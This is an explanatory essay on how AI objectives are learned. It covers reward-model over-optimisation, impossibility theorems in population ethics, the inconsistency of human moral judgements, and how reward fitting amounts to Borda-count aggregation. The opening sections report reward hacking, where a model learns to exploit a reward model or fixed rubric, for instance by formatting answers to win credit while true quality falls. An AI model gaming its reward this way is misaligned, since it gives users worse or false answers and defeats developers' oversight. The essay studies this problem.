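Suppose a reward model judges answers about medicines well, except that one answer in 1,000 is fluent but false and scores higher than any good answer. If the assistant writes five answers and picks the one with the highest score, there is about a 0.5% chance that it picks a false one. If it writes 5,000, the chance is over 99%. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but searching through more answers makes the assistant more likely to find one that the reward model misjudges.

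In experiments on this, researchers usually replace the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, because people could not score so many answers. They train a smaller reward model on the gold model's preferences, then track both scores as they train another model to score well on the smaller one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the best-known result, from Gao and colleagues (2023), who used KL divergence to measure how far the trained model's answers had moved from those of the model it started as. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined.

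In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured the decline over several rounds of training. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. After each round, they collected new comparisons on the latest model's answers and retrained the reward model. By the fourth round, every method they compared for combining old and new data kept the gold score positive even at high divergence. Pooling all the comparisons and restarting the main model from its original state each time worked best. A model that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with all of them.

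Written criteria scored by an AI judge have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, using a fixed list of criteria for each question and a weaker AI judge to decide which ones an answer met. A stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions during training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also an AI model and can be wrong, but a constant bias would lower all its scores without making them decline during training.

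Yang and colleagues blame the fixed criteria. If "well-organized" earns credit at every step, a model can learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary. When they left out a random half of the criteria at each step, the drop on science questions shrank to 16.4 points. Changing the objective from step to step therefore helped, even without any new criteria.

More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gain in the gold model's score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If their formula holds and every comparison is relevant to every question, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. The exact curve is uncertain because a plain logarithm fitted the data nearly as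 well, but both curves flatten quickly. They have not yet tested the relationship with human judges.

An inaccurate reward model doesn't always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the highest score does no harm. The harm comes when errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds such over-optimisation in RLHF, in direct preference optimization and in systems that only pick the best of several answers. Learning the function from people therefore doesn't prevent the problem if developers then treat the function as fixed and optimise it heavily.

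### Is there an acceptable function to write?

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that removing every error would not be enough. His 2018 paper *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* is subtitled "or why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI means artificial general intelligence). He starts from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and levels of well-being. Well-being is given a positive number for lives worth living and a negative number for lives so bad that it would be better not to have them.

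Total well-being, an obvious candidate for the function, can rank a vast population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are excellent. For example, 1,000 billion people with a well-being of 1.1 each have a total of 1,100 billion, while 10 billion people at 100 each have only 1,000 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this ranking the Repugnant Conclusion.

Maximizing average well-being avoids this but has its own problem. Suppose 100 people each have a well-being of 10, and we must add either one person at -5 or 100 people at 5. Adding the one person gives an average of 995/101, or about 9.85, while adding the 100 gives 7.5. Maximizing the average therefore means creating one person who suffers rather than 100 who are glad to be alive.

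It's easy to design a function that avoids either result, but much harder to find one that avoids all such results at once. Compare three populations:

- A: 10 billion people at 100.
- B: the same 10 billion at 101, plus 990 billion others at 0.05.
- C: 1,000 billion people at 1.1.

B seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, a higher total and no inequality. Yet most people would say that A is better than C. These judgements form a cycle like the car buyer's, so no utility function can respect all three. The theorems Eckersley relies on, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, derive similar contradictions from weaker assumptions. (Arrow's theorem is a comparable result about combining the preferences of a group.)

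Eckersley considers the reply that an AI could learn the function from people, or merge several moral theories into one scale. The theorems would still apply, because the result would be a complete and transitive ranking, and every such ranking violates at least one of the three judgements.

### Does uncertainty help?

His remedy is to make the ranking uncertain, either by leaving some pairs of populations unranked or by spreading probability over several complete rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one judgement then has a 1/3 chance or more of being violated. With n conflicting judgements, this minimum is 1/n. A system with an uncertain ranking could leave the decision to people.

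Leaving the system uncertain is more honest than giving it false certainty, but the designers still have to choose which judgements to doubt. If the system is certain that B is better than A and that C is better than B, transitivity commits it to ranking C above A. To avoid that, it must leave one of those two comparisons open, and the theorem doesn't determine which. The impossibility result also applies again if the system weights several utility functions by their probabilities and maximises the weighted sum, because that sum is itself a single utility function.

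The problem will never arise for many systems. The theorems are about ranking all possible populations, including ones a hundred times the size of others, and an assistant answering a question about a medicine doesn't choose between such populations. If the same people will exist whatever a system does, average utility is total utility divided by a constant, so the two always rank the options the same way. A utility function for a narrow task only has to give acceptable rankings of the options that can come up.

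Eckersley is more concerned with systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical decision support and autonomous weapons. But even choosing which of 20 patients gets a transplant doesn't require a view about populations of 1,000 billion people. Dividing a health budget between fertility treatment and intensive care comes closer to requiring one, because it affects how many people are born. The problem would apply fully to an AI that planned population policy for centuries. The argument is therefore much stronger against using a single function for everything than against using one for a limited job.

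### The defender's reply

A defender of utility functions can answer that total utility leads to the Repugnant Conclusion and average utility to the preference for one miserable person, but that neither is a fault of utility functions in general. This reply is limited because the theorems show that every function will have some fault of this kind. They don't show that every fault is intolerable, though. Some philosophers accept that C is better than A. Others might decide on reflection that adding 990 billion people at 0.05 is no improvement.

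The defender can also point out that refusing to write a function down doesn't avoid the trade-offs. A health service that has never discussed how to weigh births against intensive care still pays for a certain amount of each. Eckersley acknowledges that decision makers face such trade-offs implicitly if not explicitly. Writing the function down lets people inspect and dispute a choice that might otherwise be hidden across many budget lines.

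This is a good argument for stating trade-offs openly, but it doesn't show that all of them must fit one function. The health service might weigh births differently from one year to the next, and an agent that can't rank an egg against a wedding album can still choose one without exposing itself to a sure loss. Accepting a function is also different from maximising it. A philosopher who thinks C is better than A can do little about it, but a system that maximised total well-being and could bring about either population would work towards the 1,000 billion barely tolerable lives.

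## How consistent are human judgements?

The alternative to writing a utility function is to learn from people's judgements, which often conflict. Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a question about a medicine, and prefers the direct answer on Monday but the one with a warning on Thursday. She may have slipped on Monday by misreading one of them. Or she may be unable to compare frankness with caution, so her choice varies from day to day. If a different annotator picks the warning on Thursday, the two may simply disagree. In each case, the dataset contains one vote for each answer, but developers should correct a slip, leave an incomparable pair unranked, and look for a fair way to settle a disagreement.

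### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer when asked the same moral question more than once. They asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the responses of the 52 participants who answered at least 300 times.

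In three of the six pairs, one patient had nearly every advantage, and participants made their usual choice over 99% of the time. In one of the three harder pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years for a kidney. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours afterwards, but had no dependents and had waited only three years. Participants gave the kidney to the first patient 53% of the time. On average, each participant made their usual choice 86% of the time, and the figures for the other two hard pairs were similar.

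Someone who makes her usual choice 86% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Still, most of the 53–47 split came from real disagreement between people. If everyone had tossed a coin, the split would also have been about even, but each person's more frequent choice would have made up only about 59% of her answers over 20 showings.

Slips don't seem to explain many of the reversals. After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm it, and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials. They took longer over unusual choices than usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair above), so they weren't rushing. Reversals were more common when the two patients scored nearly the same under the weights the researchers had estimated from that participant's choices. Slips could still explain some reversals, since a participant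 who overlooked the waiting times would have confirmed her choice without noticing the mistake.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. The small gap surprised the researchers. But each single-session model learned from only about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of each person's sessions. Even when the researchers generated answers from a perfectly consistent rule, models of different sessions agreed only 89% of the time. People therefore probably agree with themselves more than the 80% figure suggests.

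### Changing one's mind

A reversal can also be an improvement, since a participant who has thought about kidney allocation for a week may have better reasons for her choices than she did at first. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in a larger group of 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

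Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been learning what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. A developer would want the later answers if participants were learning and the earlier ones if they were tired, but can't tell which from the choices alone. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices.

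The changes also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model for each participant, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, models trained on one session also tended to get worse at predicting later answers. The participants were not doctors, and the patients were fictional. The study also lasted only days, so it doesn't show how far people's moral views drift over a lifetime.

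### How often do annotators agree?

Researchers who collect judgements about AI answers usually report how often two annotators pick the same one. *TaP* (2025), which presents an automated way to generate preference data, measured this on 300 random samples. The annotators could also call a tie, and they agreed almost 80% of the time. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports agreement above 90% for LLMBar, a 2024 benchmark about how well answers follow instructions. Annotators can often check whether an answer has followed an instruction, but they can't check in the same way whether a warning improves an answer about medicine.

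Several quite different situations could produce 80% agreement. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore ties:

- All annotators share the same preferences, but each slips independently 11% of the time. Two annotators then agree 0.89² + 0.11² of the time, or about 80%.
- Nobody slips, but on every question 11% of people hold the minority view. The calculation is the same.
- Everyone agrees on 60% of the questions and the annotators split evenly on the rest. Agreement is then 60% plus half of 40%, again 80%.

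In the first situation, developers could collect more votes and the mistakes would cancel out. In the second, more votes would only give a more precise estimate of the minority's size. To tell the two situations apart, developers would have to put the same question to the same annotators again, as the kidney researchers did. If only one person judges each pair, they can't measure disagreement at all. For this reason, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses only datasets in which at least two annotators, either people or reward models, evaluated every response.

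Language models annotate more uniformly than people do. In *TaP*, models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, and with people about 80% of the time or somewhat more. Replacing human annotators with models would make a dataset more consistent, but that consistency might come from a bias the models share, and the dataset would leave out any human views the models failed to reproduce.

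### Being made to choose

The kidney studies did not let participants say they couldn't compare the patients. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what happens when someone who can't compare two options has to pick one anyway. They assume she cares about two things, each with its own utility function, and chooses using a weighted sum of the two utilities. She means to use the same weights every time, but they vary slightly between choices.

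Suppose an annotator who values frankness and caution compares a direct answer with a warning. The direct answer is 4 units better on frankness and 5 units worse on caution. If she weights the two equally, she prefers the warning by half a unit, but she switches to the direct answer if the weight on frankness rises above 5/9. With a typical variation of 0.1 in that weight, she prefers the direct answer about 29% of the time. If one answer were better on both counts, changes in the weights would never reverse her preference.

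A learner that assumes she has a single utility function will treat these reversals as errors. It will infer that she slightly prefers the warning and often makes mistakes, although she has made none. Benavoli and colleagues add that a system certain of her utilities would have no reason to defer to her.

The result fits the kidney data, where people rarely reversed their choices on one-sided pairs but often did on pairs with trade-offs. A simpler account also fits: people have one scale and make more errors when two patients are close together on it. The two accounts differ in what they predict if we double the trade-off but keep the average gap the same, so that the direct answer is 8 units better on frankness and 9 worse on caution. Under the formula, the annotator then picks the direct answer 38% of the time instead of 29%. On a single scale with errors of constant size, the rate would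 not change. Neither kidney study was designed to test this.

Stable choices don't prove that a person can compare the options. If an annotator finds two answers incomparable but gives each consideration the same weight every time, she will always pick the same one, and nobody could tell from her choices that she found them incomparable.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options may be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. They aren't equally creative either, because a slight improvement to one wouldn't make him the more creative of the two. But a dreadful painter would clearly be less creative than Mozart. If we improved this painter in small steps until he matched Michelangelo, Chang thinks no single step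 could make him incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, so anyone who thinks "comparable" has a blurred boundary can resist it. But if Chang is right, a utility function cannot represent some comparisons, and annotators couldn't express parity by pressing a "tie" button either. Chang also believes that a person whose options are on a par can commit to one and so give herself a reason to choose it. An annotator who committed to caution might then choose the cautious option consistently for years, and a learner would wrongly model her commitment as a preference she had held all along.

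### What a choice reveals about values

Even if a person never reversed herself, a learner could not work out what she values from her choices alone. A hospital official who always gives the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life may value years of life and choose sensibly, as we assume. She would make the same choices if she wanted patients to gain as few years as possible and always did the opposite of what would achieve her aim, or if she cared about nothing and followed the rule out of habit.

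*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. More observation doesn't help identify the reward function, since the paper already assumes that the learner can predict everything the person will do.

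The paper's main contribution is to show why preferring the simplest explanation fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Describing the official who wants the opposite and does the opposite takes hardly any more code than describing the sensible one, because a programmer only needs to add two minus signs. Describing the official who cares about nothing may take less, because the program contains only her behaviour, while a realistic explanation also has to separate her values from her biases. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so these claims hold only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense that nobody has fully defined.

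Nobody believes that the official is trying to shorten lives, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we rule this out using shared assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, which we could not learn just by watching her. A common assumption in machine learning is that people usually choose what they value more, with occasional random errors. It works badly when errors are systematic. If annotators tend to favour confident answers even when those answers are wrong, a learning algorithm built to allow only for random errors will infer that people value confidence.

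Armstrong's later plan for a synthesised utility function supplies some of the missing assumptions, because it counts the comparisons a person makes in her head even if she later acts against them. Suppose an annotator prefers a direct answer when she imagines a well-informed patient and a warning when she imagines a frightened one, but also believes the assistant should treat all patients alike. The procedure would give this belief priority and look for a single rule that departs least from her other two judgements.

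Armstrong worried that when such a procedure produced an absurd result in an unfamiliar case, somebody would have to notice and fix it using the same inconsistent judgement that made the procedure necessary. To illustrate with the kidney figures, suppose the repairs require ten independent decisions, each as difficult as a hard pair of patients, and the person making them gives the same answer on two occasions 76% of the time. The chance that she would make all ten decisions the same way again is then about 6%. The finished utility function would be perfectly consistent, but the same person might have produced a different one a week later.

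### Delphi

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. A user could describe an action in a few words and get a verdict such as "it's wrong", or ask which of two actions was worse. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) traced Delphi's training data to five existing datasets, all of which drew at least partly on the discussion site Reddit. Where the datasets described their annotators, those annotators were overwhelmingly white and lived in the United States.

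Delphi learned to give plausible answers about many everyday situations, but it also learned to treat different kinds of question as the same. It judged that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad" and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee. Talat and colleagues point out that the first verdict is about health and the second reflects a religious rule. Cade Metz's *New York Times* article *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* (2021) describes a test by the psychologist Joseph Austerweil, in which Delphi said that he should kill one person to save 100 others, but not to save 101. Probably nobody who contributed to the training data believed both. A model can give contradictory answers even if each person it learned from is consistent, because it has to extend their judgements to cases they never considered.

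The developers described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it represented what people think without endorsing it. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that tells users what they should do is giving moral advice, whatever its makers intended. A survey can report that 53% would give the kidney to one patient and 47% to the other, but a system that answers only "the first patient" endorses one choice. Varied opinions are useful in a survey, but they lead to contradictions when developers try to extract one set of rules from them. Talat and colleagues also argue that people develop their ethics by debating and dissenting from accepted norms, and that an average of their opinions at one moment can't replace that process.

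This criticism applies more strongly to acting on Delphi's verdicts than to using them to predict what people would say. Jiang and colleagues moved towards this more modest use in a later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States, acknowledge its biases and limited cultural awareness, and explore combining what it learned from individual cases with explicit moral principles. This combination might have caught the mistake about 100 and 101 lives, but in the kidney case it would have to favour one group's principles over the other's.

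## How does training turn conflicting judgements into one score?

Developers who train an assistant on conflicting judgements also end up favouring some people's views over others', usually without having decided whose. In RLHF, this happens mainly when they fit the reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, as an implicit aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking. In standard RLHF, this rule is essentially the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, and developers get it even if they meant to stay neutral.

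### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for ranking things from the results of paired contests. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%.

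To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator picks A and 1.31 when she picks B. If A leads by 5 and she picks B, the loss is about 5. Training adjusts the scores to make the sum of these losses over all comparisons as small as possible.

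The formula assumes that all annotators share the same hidden scores and differ only through random noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as making annotators interchangeable and treating their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. In the medicine case, 40% of annotators ranked the direct answer (A) first, the warning (B) second and the referral (C) third, while 35% ranked them B, C, A and 25% ranked them C, A, B. So 65% prefer A to B, and 75% prefer B to C. If these figures came from one shared set of scores, A would lead B by 0.62 and B would lead C by 1.10, and about 85% of annotators should prefer A to C, but only 40% do. No set of scores can reproduce all three percentages, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

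### Why the scores follow the Borda count

An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. If the developers have unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score independently of the others, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues present this theorem, which goes back in part to work on tournaments in the 1920s.

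The proof is short. Raising A's score slightly, with the other scores fixed, lowers the loss if the model was predicting fewer wins for A than A really gets, and raises it if the model was predicting too many. At the minimum, therefore, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. Every answer faces the same pool of rivals, and a higher score raises the predicted chance of beating each of them, so the answer with the higher Borda score also has the higher fitted score. (Strictly, the pool includes the answer itself, which counts as a tie, but this doesn't change the order when all answers are equally common.) *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the order stays the same if developers add the usual penalty on large scores.

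In the medicine case, A beats B 65% of the time and C 40% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.525. B beats A 35% of the time and C 75% of the time, so it scores 0.55. C scores 0.425. B ranks first, although 65% of annotators prefer A to B.

If C's fitted score is set to 0, A's is about 0.27 and B's about 0.34. The model predicts that 48% of people prefer A to B (actually 65%), 58% prefer B to C (actually 75%) and 43% prefer C to A (actually 60%). Each prediction is about 17 points too low. But each answer wins one of these comparisons and loses another, so the errors cancel and its predicted average win rate is correct.

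If the developers never show anyone C, the referral, A's Borda score becomes 0.65 and B's becomes 0.35, and A leads by 0.62, even though no annotator has changed her mind about A and B. The collective preference between two answers therefore depends on whether a third was in the comparisons. A also outranks B if the developers keep C but draw answers at random for comparison, as long as C makes up less than 30% of the draws.

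The same formula ranks AI models on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, warn that the formula's rankings are very sensitive to which models are paired, and note that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

B's lead over A is small, but the next stage of training can enlarge it. In the idealised version, training multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to the power of its score times a constant chosen by the developers. If the constant is 10, B's lead of 0.07 nearly doubles its odds against A. If it is 100, the odds rise more than 800-fold, and the assistant will almost never give A, even though 65% of annotators preferred it to B.

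Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before fitting a model. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the medicine case, each answer wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same score.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings, and the number of wordings affects the Borda scores. Suppose annotators consider a paraphrase exactly as good as the original, so comparisons between the two split evenly. The table shows each original answer's Borda score for different sets of answers judged by the same annotators.

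| Answers compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.525 | **0.55** | 0.425 |
| A, B, C and one paraphrase of B | **0.567** | 0.533 | 0.367 |
| A, B, C and three paraphrases of A | 0.51 | 0.43 | **0.53** |

Adding one paraphrase of the winning answer makes that answer lose, because A then has two rivals that it beats 65% of the time. Adding three paraphrases of the direct answer makes the referral win, because most annotators prefer a referral to any of them. Each of the three answers can win, depending only on how the language model happened to word its suggestions.

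This happens only when the annotators disagree in a way that no single score can express. If they did share one set of scores, the fitted scores would match it no matter how many paraphrases the developers added, apart from the effect of any penalty on large scores.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect on descriptions of Paris. They had a language model write the descriptions and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they trained a reward model in the standard way, descriptions about romance got the highest average score. When they added near-duplicates to the data, descriptions about art scored highest. The researchers built this case to show that the problem can occur. They don't claim to know how common it is, and real descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly into topics.

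Procaccia and colleagues reduce the effect of near-duplicate answers by giving each answer a weight that reflects how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer. For example, three answers at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a fourth answer right next to one of the outer two, the two near-duplicates have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other answers have weights of 0.34 and 0.24. They then multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. They prove that with this change, a sufficiently close duplicate has almost no effect on the scores. In the Paris test, the average scores for the three topics barely changed.

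The proof assumes that annotators feel nearly the same about answers that lie close together. Whether this holds depends on how the developers measure closeness. "Stop taking it" and "Don't stop taking it" differ by one word, and a measure that treated them as close would make them share a weight even though one could kill the patient. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that developers who use the repair don't have to find duplicates but must still specify when two answers count as close.

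### Reversing a unanimous preference

If every annotator prefers one answer to a second, the Borda count ranks the first answer higher. Any annotator with a consistent ranking who prefers the second answer to a third must also prefer the first to the third, so the first wins at least as often against every rival. But the theorem linking training to the Borda count assumed that each answer's score could be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that such a model can reverse even a unanimous preference.

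*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why with a minimal example, to which we add numbers. Suppose a reward model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its clarity and caution, where the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. There is only one annotator, so preferences are unanimous, and she cares twice as much about caution as about clarity.

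| Answer | Clarity | Caution | Annotator's value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

She prefers R to Q, but the fitted model ranks Q above R. Two of the three comparisons involve P, which differs greatly from Q and R, mainly in clarity. Putting nearly all the weight on clarity makes the model confident about those two comparisons, which lowers the loss more than ranking R above Q would.

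When annotators disagree about a pair, their disagreement keeps the weights down without the developers having to limit them, because a large gap between the pair's scores would make some of the annotators' choices very improbable.

A more flexible reward model can still fail in this way. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores from a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. They prove it by constructing cases where the failure occurs, so we don't know how often it happens in the much larger reward models that developers use, which also learn how to describe the answers.

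Hundreds of annotators rarely all agree, so the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles that answers are judged against, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. An answer could then earn a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic.

Hollender and Kraiczy propose to repair this by changing the data and keeping the usual training. In the example, the options in each comparison with P are seven to eight times as far apart as Q and R. If the options in every comparison were the same distance apart, and the comparisons were spread evenly over all directions, a weighted-sum model would respect unanimous preferences under some further assumptions, even for pairs nobody had compared. It could still go against a majority, even when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. Ge and colleagues instead replaced the training loss with an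 adapted voting rule, which also restores the guarantee for unanimous preferences but fits less easily into existing training.

### How strongly people feel

Developers may also want to find the answer that does people the most good on average, not just reflect which answers people prefer. To do that, they need to know how much each person gains. Comparisons give some information about this, since people choose more consistently when the gap between two answers is large. But large gaps are hard to tell apart. With a gap of 5, people already choose the better answer 99.3% of the time, so a gap of 10 looks almost the same.

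Gölz and colleagues study what is lost this way. They assume everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can be compared across people, which rankings alone would not justify. In their model, a person's chance of picking the answer that is better for her follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between her utilities for the two answers multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what is better for them.

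Suppose β is 5 and a question about a medicine has many possible answers, one of which describes a rare interaction. For 20% of users, that answer is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. The remaining 80% get nothing from it and 0.1 from any other answer. Its average utility is therefore 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the 20% nearly always choose it and the 80% choose it only 38% of the time. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. If each annotator makes one comparison, the data look like coin tosses, and no method can pick out the answer about the interaction.

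Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average of annotators' scores, even with only two annotators, two answers and unlimited data, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

### A limit on the loss

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method chooses. A distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

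(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

in some cases with many answers. This is the ratio of two slopes. The curve that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities is steepest where two answers are equally good and flattens as the gap grows, and the formula divides the slope at its steepest by the average slope up to the largest possible gap. If the curve were a straight line, the ratio would be 1 and nothing would be lost.

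Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this number. The number is squared because the winner and the best answer are each compared with the average rival, not with each other, so the proof has to allow for the curve twice.

| β | Chance of picking the better answer when the gap is 1 | Unavoidable worst case | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
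| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee is better when people choose less reliably. Someone who always picks the better answer makes the same choice however large the gap between the answers is, while a less reliable person's inconsistent choices give information about its size. The exact worst case for the Borda count is unknown, but for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable minimum. A voting method that doesn't give each answer a single score achieves that minimum.

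These limits apply when training is free to choose any answer. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the one they started with, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In an example where β is again 5, 97% of people value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, and the other 3% value only B, at 1. C easily beats both A and B, but B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins only 3.2%, because the 3% strongly prefer B. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, B therefore gets a higher score than A. This does no harm if the assistant can give C. But if the original model almost never produced C, and training can't move it far, the assistant has to choose between A and B. It chooses B, whose average utility is 0.03, over A, whose average utility is 0.19.

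*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the first, traces this failure to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model tends to give. In a version of RLHF with limits on the reward, distortion without a mismatch is within a constant factor of the best possible. With a mismatch, the loss grows in proportion to β and to the logarithm of how much the answers' frequencies differ between the two sets. The obvious remedy is to have people compare answers from the model about to be trained, which Lambert describes as already the ideal in industry.

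According to a lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF without a mismatch can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. That seems too favorable, since with β at 10 even the best method can lose four-fifths of the achievable utility in the worst case. But these worst cases require carefully balanced opposing groups, and the losses in an ordinary population may be far smaller.

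### Asking for more than one comparison

The special answer about the rare interaction looked like any other because each annotator made only one comparison. If each person compares it with two different rivals, the 20% will choose it both times about 99% of the time, and the 80% about 14% of the time. Overall, 31% of annotators will choose it twice, when coin tosses would give 25%. The developers can now tell that some people feel strongly about it. (This assumes that a person's two choices are independent once we know her utilities.)

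Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions on how preferences relate to the features of answers, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. They also describe how asking people to choose the best of three answers can do something similar, and how the time people take to choose may show how strongly they feel. Developers could then pursue aims other than the highest average utility. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favours the first answer, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

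Developers would also have to use the extra data differently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if a method rarely or never chooses an answer that loses a majority vote against every rival, the same minimum loss remains however many comparisons each person makes. The Borda count is one such method. If slightly fewer than 20% of users needed the answer about the rare interaction, it would narrowly lose every vote but still have by far the highest average utility. To choose it, developers would have to overrule the majority in every comparison because the minority has more at stake. Some people would consider that a mistake, so fixing the problem depends on a moral judgement as well as better data.

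Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to estimate strength of feeling from ordinary comparisons. Direct preference optimization normally assumes that all preferences are equally strong, but their method lets the model learn a range of strengths during training. They report a gain of 11.2 points in overall alignment for one small language model, and better average results across demographic groups on PRISM, a dataset built to capture differences in values. A range of strengths may describe typical data better, but the method can't recover information that the data lack. In the rare-interaction example, every pair splits evenly, so the method would have nothing to learn from.

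### The case for a single score

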